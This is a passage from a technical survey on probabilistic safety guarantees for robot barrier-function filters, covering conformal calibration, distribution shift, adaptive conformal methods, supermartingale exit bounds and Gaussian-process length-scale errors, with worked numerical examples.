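A bank can hold this many models only because each one has few parameters. In the quadrotor simulation, updating 11,341 candidates took 0.95 ms on a laptop processor, and updating 78,125 took 6.9 ms, well within the 20 ms control step. A grid with seven values per parameter has about 17,000 candidates for five parameters, but 5.8 million for eight. For a machine with many unknowns, the designer therefore has to decide beforehand which ones matter, and the quadrotor's payload shows how important that choice can be.

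## Conformal calibration of the error bound

The GP bounds require a norm that designers can rarely determine, and the members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in a 2005 book, makes weaker assumptions. The designer tests the finished model on new runs, ranks the errors by size, and takes one near the top as the margin. This works with any model, as long as future runs are statistically similar to the test runs. A barrier filter can break that condition by changing how the robot drives.

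### One score per run

Errors at neighbouring moments of a run are similar, so they don't count as separate samples. The designer therefore gives each run a single score, the largest model error along it:

$$s = \sup_{t\in[0,T]}\|\varepsilon(x(t),u(t))\| .$$

A constant margin $r$ of at least $s$ keeps the robot safe for the whole run. (A sensor that reads at intervals of $\Delta t$ can miss a peak between readings. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues cover this by adding $L\Delta t$ to the largest recorded error, where $L$ limits how fast the error can change.)

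Suppose the designer has 200 runs and accepts a margin that fails on 10% of new ones. If the new run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. It lies at or below the 181st smallest of the 200 scores with probability at least $181/201 = 90.05\%$. The 180th would give only 89.55%, so the margin is the 181st. In general, for $n$ runs and an allowed failure probability $p$, the rank is

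$$k = \lceil (1-p)(n+1)\rceil .$$

The argument only requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the runs does not change the scores' joint distribution. Independent runs meet this requirement if they use the same controller and their starting states come from the same distribution.

The 90% is an average over all possible calibration sets, and a particular set can give lower coverage. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) gives the exact distribution of coverage across these sets, which is a beta distribution. For the 181st smallest of 200 scores, the coverage has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and nearly half of all calibration sets give less than 90%.

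A stricter version applies to the calibration set in hand. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the rank

$$k = \lceil (1-\bar p)\,n\rceil, \qquad \bar p = p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.087, so $\bar p = 0.013$ and the margin is the 198th score. With 95% confidence, this margin covers at least 90% of new runs.

The formula is more conservative than necessary, because the 188th score already gives 95% confidence according to the beta distribution. The difference matters most when runs are hard to collect, because each rule needs a minimum number of runs to give a finite margin.

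| Allowed failures | Fewest runs, average guarantee | Fewest runs, 95% confidence, formula above | Fewest runs, 95% confidence, beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 150 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 600 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | about 15,000 | 299 |

### The bound in a barrier filter

Hsu and Tsukamoto use the calibrated score $q$ as the constant margin $r$ in the robust barrier condition, with a fully learned nominal model. Their theorem states that a robot starting in the safe set stays there until time $T$ with probability at least $1-p$, averaged over calibration sets as well as new runs. The proof combines the ranking argument with the exponential argument for a constant margin. They don't assume a kernel, a noise distribution or a particular model structure.

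These methods assume noise-free calibration data. Noise inflates the score because the score is the maximum error over a run. For example, the wall robot's range sensor gives labels with noise of 0.07 m/s, and a 10 s run has 100 readings. Even for a perfect model, the largest of the 100 noisy errors would typically be about 0.19 m/s. The resulting margin would be safe, but it would stop the robot almost 10 cm further from the wall than necessary.

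Their definition also requires that, whatever value $q$ takes, some allowed command satisfies the condition in every state. Limited motors may not manage this. For such cases, Hsu and Tsukamoto calibrate a second quantity, the largest shortfall $\rho$ in the barrier condition along a run. If $q_\rho$ is its calibrated bound and the two allowed failure probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$h(x(t)) \ \ge\ e^{-\gamma t}h(x(0)) - \frac{q_\rho}{\gamma}\left(1-e^{-\gamma t}\right)$$

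throughout the run with probability at least $1-p_1-p_2$. This is the depth formula from input-to-state safety with a measured shortfall in it, so it bounds a violation without excluding one. They collect the data for $\rho$ while the robot runs with the filter it will actually use. They do not require this of the data for $q$.

### The margin changes the errors it must cover

The runs that determine $q$ have to come before the filter that uses it. Hsu and Tsukamoto let the calibration runs use other controllers and assume that the new run's score is still exchangeable with the old ones. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues objected to this in June 2026 because the margin determines the filter's commands, which determine where the robot goes, and the errors depend on both the commands and the robot's position. They call the result a policy-induced distribution shift, where "policy" means the rule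 that turns states into commands.

Their example has one state variable, with the safe set $x \ge 0$:

$$\text{model: } \dot x = u, \qquad \text{truth: } \dot x = -(1+x)\,u .$$

The model has the wrong sign for the input gain. Every calibration run starts at a point drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and applies the constant command $u = -0.3$ for 2 s. The model predicts that this command drives the system towards the limit, but it actually drives the system away at a rate of $0.3(1+x)$, so every run is safe.

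The model error is $-(2+x)u$, and its size grows along each run because $x$ grows. The exact 90% quantile of the largest error is

$$r = 0.3\left(1 + 1.9\,e^{0.6}\right) \approx 1.34 .$$

With a decay rate of 0.5, the filter then requires $u \ge 1.34 - 0.5x$. The requested input is still $-0.3$, so the filter overrides it and sends $u = 1.34 - 0.5x$. In the model, this input pushes the system strongly away from the limit, but the true system moves towards it.

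| | Calibration runs | Filtered runs |
|---|---|---|
| Command while $0 \le x \le 1$ | −0.3 | 0.84 to 1.34 |
| True motion at the start | 0.3 to 0.6 away from the limit | 1.3 to 1.7 towards it |
| Largest error in a run | 0.85 to 1.39 | at least 2.5 |
| Safe runs | all | none |

Even when it starts from $x = 1$, the filtered system crosses the limit after about 0.63 s. A larger margin doesn't help, because at $x = 0$ the filter's command equals the margin $r$ and the error is $2r$, twice whatever margin the designer chooses.

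Hsu and Tsukamoto mention relaxing exchangeability by giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new one. The guaranteed coverage then falls by an amount that depends on how much the two score distributions differ. In this example the distributions don't overlap, so weighting leaves either an infinite margin or no useful guarantee.

The example proves that calibration on safe runs can produce a filter that always fails. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because few designers would get the sign of the input gain wrong and not notice in the first filtered run. Another of the group's tests, a simulated quadrotor flying between columns, shows a milder and more plausible shift. A larger margin makes the quadrotor stop more abruptly, and abrupt stops bring out damping that the model omits, so the model error grows with the margin meant to cover it.

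The designer can avoid this circularity without new theory by picking a margin $r$ in advance, running the filter with that margin 200 times, and checking whether the 198th smallest score is below $r$. If it is, the ordinary conformal guarantee applies to that filter, since the calibration runs and the future runs use the same policy. However, the designer has to run the filter before knowing whether its margin is large enough.

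### A budget for the shift

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee for the next filter before it runs. They work in episodes. In episode $j$, the robot drives with margin $r_j$, and the stricter ranking rule turns the recorded scores into a threshold $q_j$. This threshold is valid for the current filter. To carry it over to a filter with another margin $r$, they assume a limit on how much the change can matter. From the same starting state, the largest error in a run may change by at most

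$$\kappa\,|r - r_j| .$$

This is the budget for the shift. The next margin is the smallest $r$ that covers both the threshold and the budget, $r \ge q_j + \kappa|r-r_j|$. For $\kappa < 1$ the solution is

$$r_{j+1} = \begin{cases}\dfrac{q_j-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j \ge r_j,\\[2ex] \dfrac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j < r_j.\end{cases}$$

With $\kappa = 0.3$ and a current margin of 0.30 m/s, if the threshold is 0.20 m/s, the rule lowers the margin only to 0.223 m/s, because the new filter may encounter larger errors than the old one did. If the threshold is 0.40 m/s, the rule raises the margin above the threshold, to 0.443 m/s.

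With confidence $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the next filter keeps the robot safe in at least a fraction $1-p$ of runs. This confidence applies to each episode separately. For twenty episodes at $\delta = 0.05$, the failure probabilities add up to 1, so the theorem does not ensure that all twenty guarantees hold together.

The method grew out of *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), which considered a car whose driving changes how pedestrians walk, which in turn changes the safety distance the car needs. The earlier method has to start from a distance known to be safe. The barrier version accepts any starting margin, but then the first episode has no guarantee.

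Repeating the update should bring the margin to a value $r_\star$ at which the filter's own errors match its margin. Write $e_j$ for the distance from $r_\star$ and $\eta_j$ for the error in estimating the quantile from a finite number of runs. Then

$$e_{j+1} \ \le\ \frac{2\kappa}{1-\kappa}\,e_j + \frac{|\eta_j|}{1-\kappa} .$$

The first factor is below 1 exactly when $\kappa < 1/3$. In that case, if the estimation errors never exceed $C$, the margin ends up within $C/(1-3\kappa)$ of $r_\star$. For $\kappa = 0.3$ this bound is ten times $C$, so the guarantee is weak when $\kappa$ is close to $1/3$. The condition is sufficient but apparently not necessary, because the margins also settled in tests with $\kappa = 0.6$ and $\kappa = 0.8$.

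The budget cannot fix the sign-error example. At $x = 1$ the error changes by 3 for every unit of command, so $\kappa$ is at least 3. The filter's errors also always exceed its margin, and with $\kappa$ this large, no new margin satisfies the inequality. The method then fails openly instead of certifying a dangerous filter.

The method depends on $\kappa$, but the formula for it is hard to use. It multiplies the sensitivity of the commands to the margin by the sensitivity of the errors to the commands. The second factor contains a term that grows exponentially with the length of the run, because the proof assumes that two slightly different paths can keep drifting apart throughout the run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore allow the designer to estimate this sensitivity from data, though the resulting guarantee holds with lower confidence.

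### Seventeen obstacles

The main test of the barrier filter is a simulated robot crossing a maze of 17 round obstacles in 12 s. In the model, the robot moves exactly as commanded. In the simulation, each obstacle rotates nearby commands by 10 to 32 degrees, and the robot drifts slightly. Each episode had 200 calibration runs and 500 evaluation runs, with $p = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 0.3$. The table gives the results after twenty episodes. Coverage is the fraction of runs in which the model error never exceeded the margin.

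| How the designer sets the margin | Final margin | Coverage | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0 | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 0.668 | 100% |
| Recalibrated each episode, no budget | 2.336 | 0.872 | 100% |
| Recalibrated with the budget | 2.380 | 0.998 | 100% |

One-time calibration clearly misses its coverage target of 0.9, so distribution shift occurs even with a sensible model. The error exceeded its bound in a third of the runs, but none of them left the safe set.

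A run counts as uncovered if the error exceeds the margin at any moment and in any direction, but only an error towards an obstacle can cause a violation. Rotating a command by 32 degrees produces an error 55% as large as the command, yet a robot driving straight away from an obstacle loses only 15% of its speed in that direction. The error also exceeded the margin only slightly. With a decay rate of 10 per second, an error of 2.38 m/s against a margin of 2.246 m/s could push the robot at most about 1.3 cm past the edge of the safe set, even if the error pointed straight at the obstacle.

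The maze results support the claim that the new method keeps its error bound valid, but not that it makes the robot safer than the simpler rules do. All three filters with a margin had zero violations in 500 independent runs, which means, with 95% confidence, that each has a failure rate below 0.6% for this simulator and these starting states. That is a much stronger bound than the theorem's 10%, but the theorem applies before the new filter's first run.

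The gap between 0.872 and 0.998 is also hard to interpret. Both recalibration rules stop changing at the same point, where the threshold equals the margin, so after twenty episodes they should nearly agree. Their margins differ by only 2%, but the scores lie so close together that this changes the coverage by 13 percentage points. The rule with the budget reacts more strongly when the threshold rises than when it falls, so random variation tends to leave its margin slightly high, which may explain part of its better coverage. If the rule without a budget used the 198th score, as its definition implies, it should have covered about 98.5% of runs once it had settled. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do not explain why it covered so much less.

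They list $\kappa = 0.3$ among the experiment's settings and show no calculation for it. This value can't have come from their formula. The requested command steers towards the goal with a gain of 0.6 per second, so over 12 s the exponential term is at least $e^{7.2}$, or about 1,300. The true sensitivity is probably far smaller, since steering towards a common goal brings paths together and the formula treats the gain as if it drove them apart. Still, the guarantee for the maze depends on whether the chosen value is correct.

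The method also needs a lot of driving. Calibration used 4,000 runs, in 20 episodes of 200, although the margin settled after about two episodes. The starting margin came from runs without any margin, about three quarters of which are unsafe in this maze. Unsafe runs are acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot would need a cautious starting margin.

On the quadrotor, the iterative rule improved performance. One-time calibration gave a margin too large for the vehicle to enter the corridor, so it got stuck outside. The iterative rule found a smaller margin that let the vehicle through while keeping the required distance from the columns.

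### Correcting the bound during operation

Adaptive conformal methods don't predict the shift at all. The robot checks its error bound at every step and adjusts it after each miss. Gibbs and Candès introduced the idea in 2021. The filter keeps a working failure level $p_t$ and uses the $(1-p_t)$ quantile of past errors as its bound. After each step it updates

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \lambda\,(p - m_t),$$

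where $m_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a learning rate. A miss lowers $p_t$, which raises the bound. Steps without a miss let the bound come down slowly.

Their theorem needs no assumption about the data, so a shift caused by the filter's own commands does not invalidate it. After $N$ steps, the share of misses differs from $p$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(p_1,\,1-p_1)+\lambda}{N\lambda} .$$

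With $p = p_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, this bound is $19/N$. After 1,000 steps, the share of misses lies between 8.1% and 11.9%. After 100 steps, it could be anywhere from 0% to 29%.

The guarantee concerns the average miss rate over time. A 10% miss rate amounts to an average of six seconds per minute, and the theorem doesn't limit when those seconds occur. They could all occur when the robot is next to the wall, where a miss matters. A bound that was infinite on nine steps out of ten and zero on the tenth would have the same average miss rate.

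Infinite bounds occur in practice. Starting from $p_t = 0.1$ with the same learning rate, three misses in a row take $p_t$ to −0.035. The theorem then requires an infinite bound until $p_t$ has recovered, which takes about eight steps. A barrier filter has no solution with an infinite margin, so the robot needs a fallback during these steps, just after its model has proved wrong.

Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2024), in *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, use such a bound in a predictive controller with barrier constraints, for robots with unknown random motion. At each step they compare the value of the barrier condition predicted earlier with its value at the observed state, and tighten the constraint by a quantile of these differences. Over a planning horizon of $H$ steps, they guarantee that the average probability of being safe is at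 least

$$1 - p - \frac{p+\lambda}{H\lambda} .$$

With the values above, the ten-step guarantee is only 60%. The last term always exceeds $1/H$, so no learning rate can raise the guarantee to 80%.

The safety filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) can still act when the bound is infinite. It uses a learned estimate of how safe each command is, based on reachability analysis instead of a barrier function. When the corrected estimate falls too low, as it does with an infinite bound, the filter hands control to a second learned policy whose only objective is to stay safe. The paper calls the result a "soft safety guarantee" because it limits how often the task controller's commands lead to a low value of the learned estimate. It does not certify that the estimate is right or that the backup policy can keep the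 robot safe.

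## From a safe step to a safe run

A filter that runs at 50 Hz checks 3,000 commands in a minute. If each check is right with probability 99% and failures are independent, the chance of a minute without a single failed barrier condition is

$$0.99^{3000} \approx 8\times10^{-14}.$$

A robot far from the boundary can fail the barrier condition at one step and still stay in the safe set. Even so, a 99% chance of meeting the condition at each step does not imply a 99% chance of staying safe for the whole run. To calculate the chance for the run, the designer has to know whether the filter's errors repeat or change from step to step.

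### Three meanings of 99%

A pointwise guarantee holds at one state or one moment, a uniform guarantee holds at every state at once, and a trajectory guarantee covers a whole run.

The Bayesian filter of Dhiman and colleagues starts from a pointwise guarantee and stretches it over a short interval. At each update, the barrier condition must hold with a chosen probability and with a margin $\zeta$ to spare. If $L_f$ limits how sharply the dynamics vary with the state, the same command stays safe for a time

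$$\tau \le \frac{1}{L_f}\ln\left(1+\frac{L_f\,\zeta}{(L_f+\gamma)\,L_h\,\|\dot x\|}\right).$$

For the robot closing on the wall at 0.4 m/s, with a decay rate of 2 per second, $\zeta = 0.05$ m/s and $L_f = 1$ per second, this gives an interval of 41 ms. A minute contains about 1,500 such intervals, each with its own failure probability, and the theorem does not combine these probabilities.

The simplest way to combine the failure probabilities of individual steps is the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of those probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. To keep the failure probability of a 3,000-step run below 1%, it is enough for each step to fail with probability below 1 in 300,000. Under a normal distribution, this raises the multiplier on the standard deviation only from 2.3 to 4.5, but that already exceeds the 3.33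 that a robot with 30% uncertainty in its input gain can tolerate. With Cantelli's inequality, the multiplier would be 548.

The table shows the probability of a run without a failed condition when each step has a 99% guarantee.

| Length of run | Independent failures | Union bound | One fixed error, same margin throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 99% | at least 99% | 99% |
| 1 second | 61% | at least 50% | 99% |
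| 1 minute | about 0% | no guarantee | 99% |

### Errors that repeat

The last column describes a robot that doesn't know the slope of its floor. Suppose the filter's margin covers the slope's push on 99% of the floors where the robot might work. On those floors, the condition holds at every step of every run. On the other 1%, it can fail every time the robot presses against the limit. A longer run doesn't change these percentages, because the slope is fixed once the floor is chosen.

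The same reasoning applies to an error that varies from place to place but not over time, provided the bound is uniform. With probability $1-\delta$, a uniform GP band contains the entire error function. If it does, the barrier condition holds wherever the robot goes, for a minute or for a year, so the bound needs no correction for time. The designer has already paid for this through a larger multiplier $\beta$. (A conformal score taken over a whole run also avoids the correction, but only for runs of the calibrated length.)

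Adding up pointwise guarantees with the union bound is no substitute here, because the unknown error helps to determine which states the robot reaches.

### Searching for a barrier with a guaranteed probability

Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, use a uniform band to find the barrier itself, which most filters take as given. They assume that the input gain $g$ is known and fit one GP to each of the $n$ components of the drift $f$. Each band holds everywhere with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. They take its greatest width, so that $f(x)$ lies in $\mu(x)+\mathcal D$ for a box $\mathcal D$ of fixed size, with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. (The product treats the components as independent. The union bound gives $1-n\varepsilon$ without that assumption, which is almost the same for small $\varepsilon$.)

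They then look for a function $B$ that is at most zero on the starting set and positive on the forbidden set. In every state, some allowed input must also satisfy

$$\nabla B^\top\big(\mu(x)+d+g(x)u\big) \le 0 \qquad\text{for all } d\in\mathcal D .$$

If the band is correct, $B$ never rises along a run, so the robot cannot reach the forbidden set from the starting set. The robot therefore stays safe for all time with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

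The search uses a finite list of inputs and a polynomial with unknown coefficients. A solver finds coefficients that meet the conditions at a sample of states. A second query checks whether the conditions fail at any state in the region. If it finds such a state, that state joins the sample and the search repeats. If none exists, the polynomial is a valid barrier. The loop may run forever, and failure to find a barrier does not prove that the system is unsafe.

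Their test case is a simulated jet engine with two state variables, for mass flow and pressure rise, and nine possible inputs. They fitted the GPs to 35 noisy samples and chose a box of ±0.05. The norm and the information gain in the formula for $\beta$ were too hard to compute, so they estimated the probability that the box holds by Monte Carlo. The estimate from a million realisations was between 0.9839 and 0.9905, and they report 0.9839 as the lower bound on safety.

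The figure of 0.9839 is hard to interpret because the paper does not define a realisation. The largest standard deviation of the GPs is 0.036, so the box covers 1.4 standard deviations at the least certain state. A normal variable stays within that range only 84% of the time, so draws from the GP posterior could not have given 98% for all states at once. If each realisation was a fresh set of noisy samples, compared with the engine's true equations, then 0.9839 is a fair estimate, but it can be obtained only in simulation.

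The printed polynomial also fails the paper's conditions. At the corner $(1,-1)$ of the starting set it is about +34, and at $(0,-0.32)$ it rises whatever the input. A misprinted coefficient might explain both. The second failure is less serious because that state is deep inside the safe region, where the usual barrier condition would let $B$ rise at a limited rate. As printed, the theorem still does not cover this example. A designer who follows the method should also test each input against all four corners of the box, since the published controller tests it against only one arbitrarily chosen error.

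### Noise that is new at every step

Gusts are different from a sloping floor because they partly cancel. Let the robot stand 0.5 m from the wall with a requested command of zero, and let a gust move it by up to 6 mm in either direction every 20 ms, with all values equally likely. If every gust blew towards the wall at full strength, the robot would reach it in 1.7 s. With independent gusts, the standard deviation of its total displacement after a full minute is only

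$$\sqrt{3000\times 12\ \text{mm}^2} \approx 190\ \text{mm}.$$

Unlike a worst-case margin, a probabilistic bound can account for this cancellation, but only for a limited time. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give the example $x_{k+1} = u_k + d_k$ with standard normal noise and the safe set $|x|<1$. Even with the best command, zero, the state has an over 30% chance of being outside the safe set at each step, so the system eventually fails. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) likewise uses a finite horizon, and notes that under unbounded noise the system eventually enters an unsafe region with probability 1.

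The filter's condition now constrains the average next value of $h$:

$$\mathbb E\big[h(x_{k+1})\mid \text{history up to } k\big] \ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0\le\gamma<1 .$$

This is the discrete barrier condition with the next value of $h$ replaced by its expectation. For the wall, where $h$ is a distance, zero-mean gusts leave the average of $h$ unchanged. They shift it if $h$ is curved. With $h = R^2 - x^2$, for example, noise in $x$ of variance $\sigma^2$ lowers the average by $\sigma^2$, and the filter has to allow for that.

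### The exit probability from Ville's inequality

An average at each step says nothing directly about the worst moment of a run. An inequality that Ville proved in 1939 connects the two. Let $W_k$ be a quantity that is never negative and whose expected next value never exceeds its current one, which makes it a supermartingale. Then

$$\mathbb P\big(W_k > \lambda \text{ for some } k\big) \ \le\ \frac{W_0}{\lambda}.$$

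This holds because $W_k$ behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or unfavorable. A gambler who stops once the money passes $\lambda$ still has at most $W_0$ on average. Since the money is never negative, this average is at least $\lambda$ times the probability of passing $\lambda$.

To apply this to a run of $K$ steps, suppose that $h$ never exceeds some value $B$, and define

$$W_k = (1-\gamma)^{-K}B - (1-\gamma)^{-k}h(x_k).$$

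For $k\le K$ this is non-negative because $h\le B$. The expectation condition makes its expected next value no larger than its current one. If $h$ drops below zero at some step, $W_k$ exceeds $(1-\gamma)^{-K}B$ at that step. Ville's inequality then bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps:

$$P_{\text{exit}} \ \le\ 1-\frac{(1-\gamma)^K h(x_0)}{B}.$$

Bounds of this type go back to Kushner in 1967, and Steinhardt and Tedrake extended them to finite-horizon verification in 2012.

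The bound depends on the starting distance only as a fraction of $B$, so for the robot standing at 0.5 m in a room with $B = 10$ m, it is 95% even before the first gust. The decay rate loosens the bound further. At 50 Hz, a decay rate of 2 per second is $\gamma = 0.04$ per step, so after one second $(1-\gamma)^K$ has fallen to 0.13 and no starting point can bring the bound below 87%. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) also points out that requiring an upper limit $B$ excludes common choices of $h$, such as polynomials.

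### A sharper bound from the size of each step

Cosner and colleagues replace Ville's inequality with one that Freedman proved in 1975. It needs no upper limit on $h$, but makes two assumptions about the noise at every step:

- $h$ never falls more than $D$ below its expected value.
- The variance of the next $h$, given the history, is at most $\sigma^2$.

Write $\lambda = (1-\gamma)^K h(x_0)$ for what the decay leaves of the starting value, and $V = K\sigma^2$ for the total variance. Their theorem then gives

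$$P_{\text{exit}} \ \le\ \left(\frac{V}{V+\lambda D}\right)^{(\lambda D+V)/D^2} e^{\lambda/D}.$$

The bound uses only $D$ and $\sigma^2$, so it survives a change in the noise distribution as long as both limits still hold.

Cosner and colleagues compare the two bounds for $B=10$, $K=100$ and $D=1$. With these values, the two formulas give the following upper bounds on the exit probability.

| $\lambda$ | Ville | Freedman, $\sigma=0.1$ | Freedman, $\sigma=0.2$ | Freedman, $\sigma=0.3$ |
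|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 27% | 65% | 81% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.3% | 10% | 31% |
| 7 | 30% | 0.007% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 9.9 | 1% | under 0.001% | 0.06% | 1.6% |

Ville's bound does not depend on the variance, so it cannot improve when the noise is small. It is tighter than Freedman's bound only at the two ends of the last column. Cosner and colleagues prove that Freedman's bound is at least as tight whenever $\lambda D \ge V$ and $\lambda \le B - 2.6D$. These conditions are stricter than necessary. For $\sigma = 0.3$, no value of $\lambda$ meets both, yet Freedman's bound is clearly tighter at $\lambda = 5$ and $\lambda = 7$.

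The robot standing in gusts has $D = 6$ mm, $V = 36{,}000$ mm² and $\lambda = 500$ mm, with no decay. The bound for the full minute is 3.4% and the actual probability is about 0.8%, so the bound is useful but not tight.

A small error that repeats at every step can make the bound useless. Suppose the floor also pushes the robot towards the wall at 5 mm/s, or 0.1 mm per step. The theorem has a version for an average loss of $c$ per step, with $\lambda = h(x_0) - cK$. Over a minute the push uses up 300 of the 500 mm, and the bound rises to 58%. At 10 mm/s the theorem gives no guarantee. Learning therefore has to remove the repeating part of the error before a bound of this kind can cover the rest.

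The theorem can also bound how deep a violation goes, which allows a comparison with input-to-state safety. Cosner and colleagues use the system $x_{k+1} = 0.99\,x_k + d_k$ with $h = x$ and disturbances of at most 1. If the system starts on the boundary, it can be at most 63 deep after 100 steps. If the noise has variance 1/3, Freedman's bound gives at most a 0.3% chance of going deeper than 40. This bound is very conservative, since the standard deviation of $x$ after 100 steps is only about 4. After 400 steps, the bound on the probability of going deeper than 90 is 93%, which is too loose to be useful. The proof ignores the pull back towards the boundary that the barrier condition exerts on a robot outside the set, and that pull matters a great deal over a long run.

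The paper's larger test simulates a two-legged robot walking past a round obstacle, with 5,000 trials at three steps per second. There $h$, the distance to the obstacle, has no upper limit, so Ville's bound does not apply. The guarantee covers only the sampled instants, and the method had not yet run on hardware.

### Adding up failure budgets

Most robots face both unknown dynamics and random noise. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024) treats the two separately for a system $x_{k+1} = f(x_k) + v_k$, where $f$ is fixed but unknown and $v_k$ is fresh noise at each step. It builds a GP band to cover $f$, then uses a supermartingale argument to bound the probability that the noise drives the system out of the safe set. This bound is guaranteed only if the band contains $f$. If the band does so with 95% confidence and the noise causes an exit in at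 most 3.4% of runs, then by the union bound the band holds and the system stays safe with probability at least 91.6%. *Data-Driven Permissible Safe Control with Barrier Certificates* (2024) also combines GPs with stochastic barriers, but looks for the full set of safe commands instead of a single controller.

A learned model can also enter one filter in two places. Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, study machines whose connections, friction and inputs are known but whose stored energy has to be learned. To get relative degree one, they subtract a multiple of the kinetic energy $T$ from a position limit $\varphi$:

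$$h(q,p) = \varphi(q) - \frac{T(q,p)}{\nu}, \qquad \nu > 0 ,$$

where $q$ is the position and $p$ the momentum. An error in the learned energy now changes the safe set itself as well as the predicted motion. The filter protects against each effect separately:

1. It replaces $T$ by the upper edge of a credible band, which shrinks the safe set. The band fails with probability at most $\eta_1$.
2. It tightens the barrier condition by the worst drift in a credible ellipsoid, which fails with probability at most $\eta_2$.

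By the union bound, the robot stays in the true safe set for all time with posterior probability at least $1-(\eta_1+\eta_2)$, which is 90% when each budget is 5%. This requires both sets to hold uniformly, that is, across the whole region at once. Leung and Paré give the multiplier $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\eta)}$, about 2.4 at 5%, for a single state. A grid argument like that of Lederer and colleagues extends the guarantee to the whole region.

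Adding the two failure probabilities may overstate the risk, because both sets come from the same learned energy function. If one bad fit makes both sets invalid, the true failure probability is closer to 5% than to 10%. The union bound still holds in that case, but multiplying the two success probabilities would require the failures to be independent.

The simulations used a mass on a spring, with 20 noisy observations per trial. The violation rate rose with the total budget, fell with more data, and depended more on the energy budget than on the drift budget. A designer who wants fewer violations on this system should therefore tighten the energy band first. The trials do not quite test the theorem, because they kept one true oscillator and redrew the measurement noise, while the theorem averages over energy functions drawn from the posterior. The paper also shows runs with both budgets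 at 50%, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Constraining the run or the severity

The designer can also put the long-run probability of safety directly into the barrier condition. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021) uses the probability of staying safe over the coming horizon as $h$. The filter keeps this probability above a chosen level, so each step requires only an instantaneous check but still accounts for how small risks accumulate. The follow-up, *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024), uses a horizon that either moves along with the robot or shrinks toward a fixed end. The method avoids the slack in Ville's and Freedman's bounds, but the filter needs the safe probability and its rate of change at every state. If these values are computed from a learned model, errors in the model make them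 inaccurate.

An exit probability counts a 1 cm overshoot and a full-speed collision as the same event, whereas risk measures distinguish them. The most common risk measure in this area is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes, which Kim and colleagues used to select decay rates. A CVaR barrier condition requires, for example, that the average of $h(x_{k+1})$ over its worst 5% of values be at least $(1-\gamma)h(x_k)$.

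The worst 5% of gust displacements at the wall average 5.7 mm per step, so the filter would need a margin of 0.285 m/s, almost as large as the worst-case margin of 0.3 m/s. Because the filter applies the risk measure separately at each step, it doesn't benefit from gusts cancelling out over a run. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) argues more generally that CVaR-based controllers can be quite conservative and are tractable only for a small class of dynamics and constraints.

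## What happens when the assumed error bound is wrong

A guarantee for a whole run depends on the error bound. To get that bound, the designer chooses a kernel, a length scale, a norm and a noise level, and assumes that the robot still moves as it did when it collected the data. If any of these is wrong, the filter keeps solving its quadratic program and its output looks normal.

### A length scale that is too long

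Take the robot and the line on the floor in front of the wall. The robot has measured the unmodelled push at two places, 50 cm before the line and 50 cm past it. Both readings are zero and free of noise. For a squared exponential kernel with unit prior variance and data at 0 and 1, the variance halfway between them is

$$\sigma^2(0.5) = 1 - \frac{2\,k(0.5)^2}{1+k(1)} .$$

With a length scale of 1, the kernel values are $k(0.5)=0.88$ and $k(1)=0.61$, and the standard deviation is 0.17. Reducing the length scale to 0.2 lowers $k(0.5)$ to 0.04 and raises the standard deviation to nearly 1.0, about what it would be if the robot had no measurements.

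Now let the prior standard deviation be 0.3 m/s, the multiplier 2 and the decay rate 2 per second. Suppose also that both measurements missed a ramp that covers the 40 cm around the line and pushes the robot towards the wall at 0.3 m/s.

| Length scale | Margin at the line | Without the ramp | With the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.10 m/s | stops 5 cm short | settles 10 cm past |
| 0.2 m | 0.60 m/s | stops 26 cm short | stops 14 cm short |

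To cover the ramp with the longer length scale, the multiplier would have to be 5.7.

Designers usually fit the length scale to the data. The typical procedure, described in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026), is to maximise the marginal likelihood (the probability density that the GP assigns to the measured values) and then keep the fitted length scale fixed while computing the bounds. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) warn in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* that this can produce overconfident length scales, particularly when data are scarce, because short and long length scales then explain the measured values about equally well.

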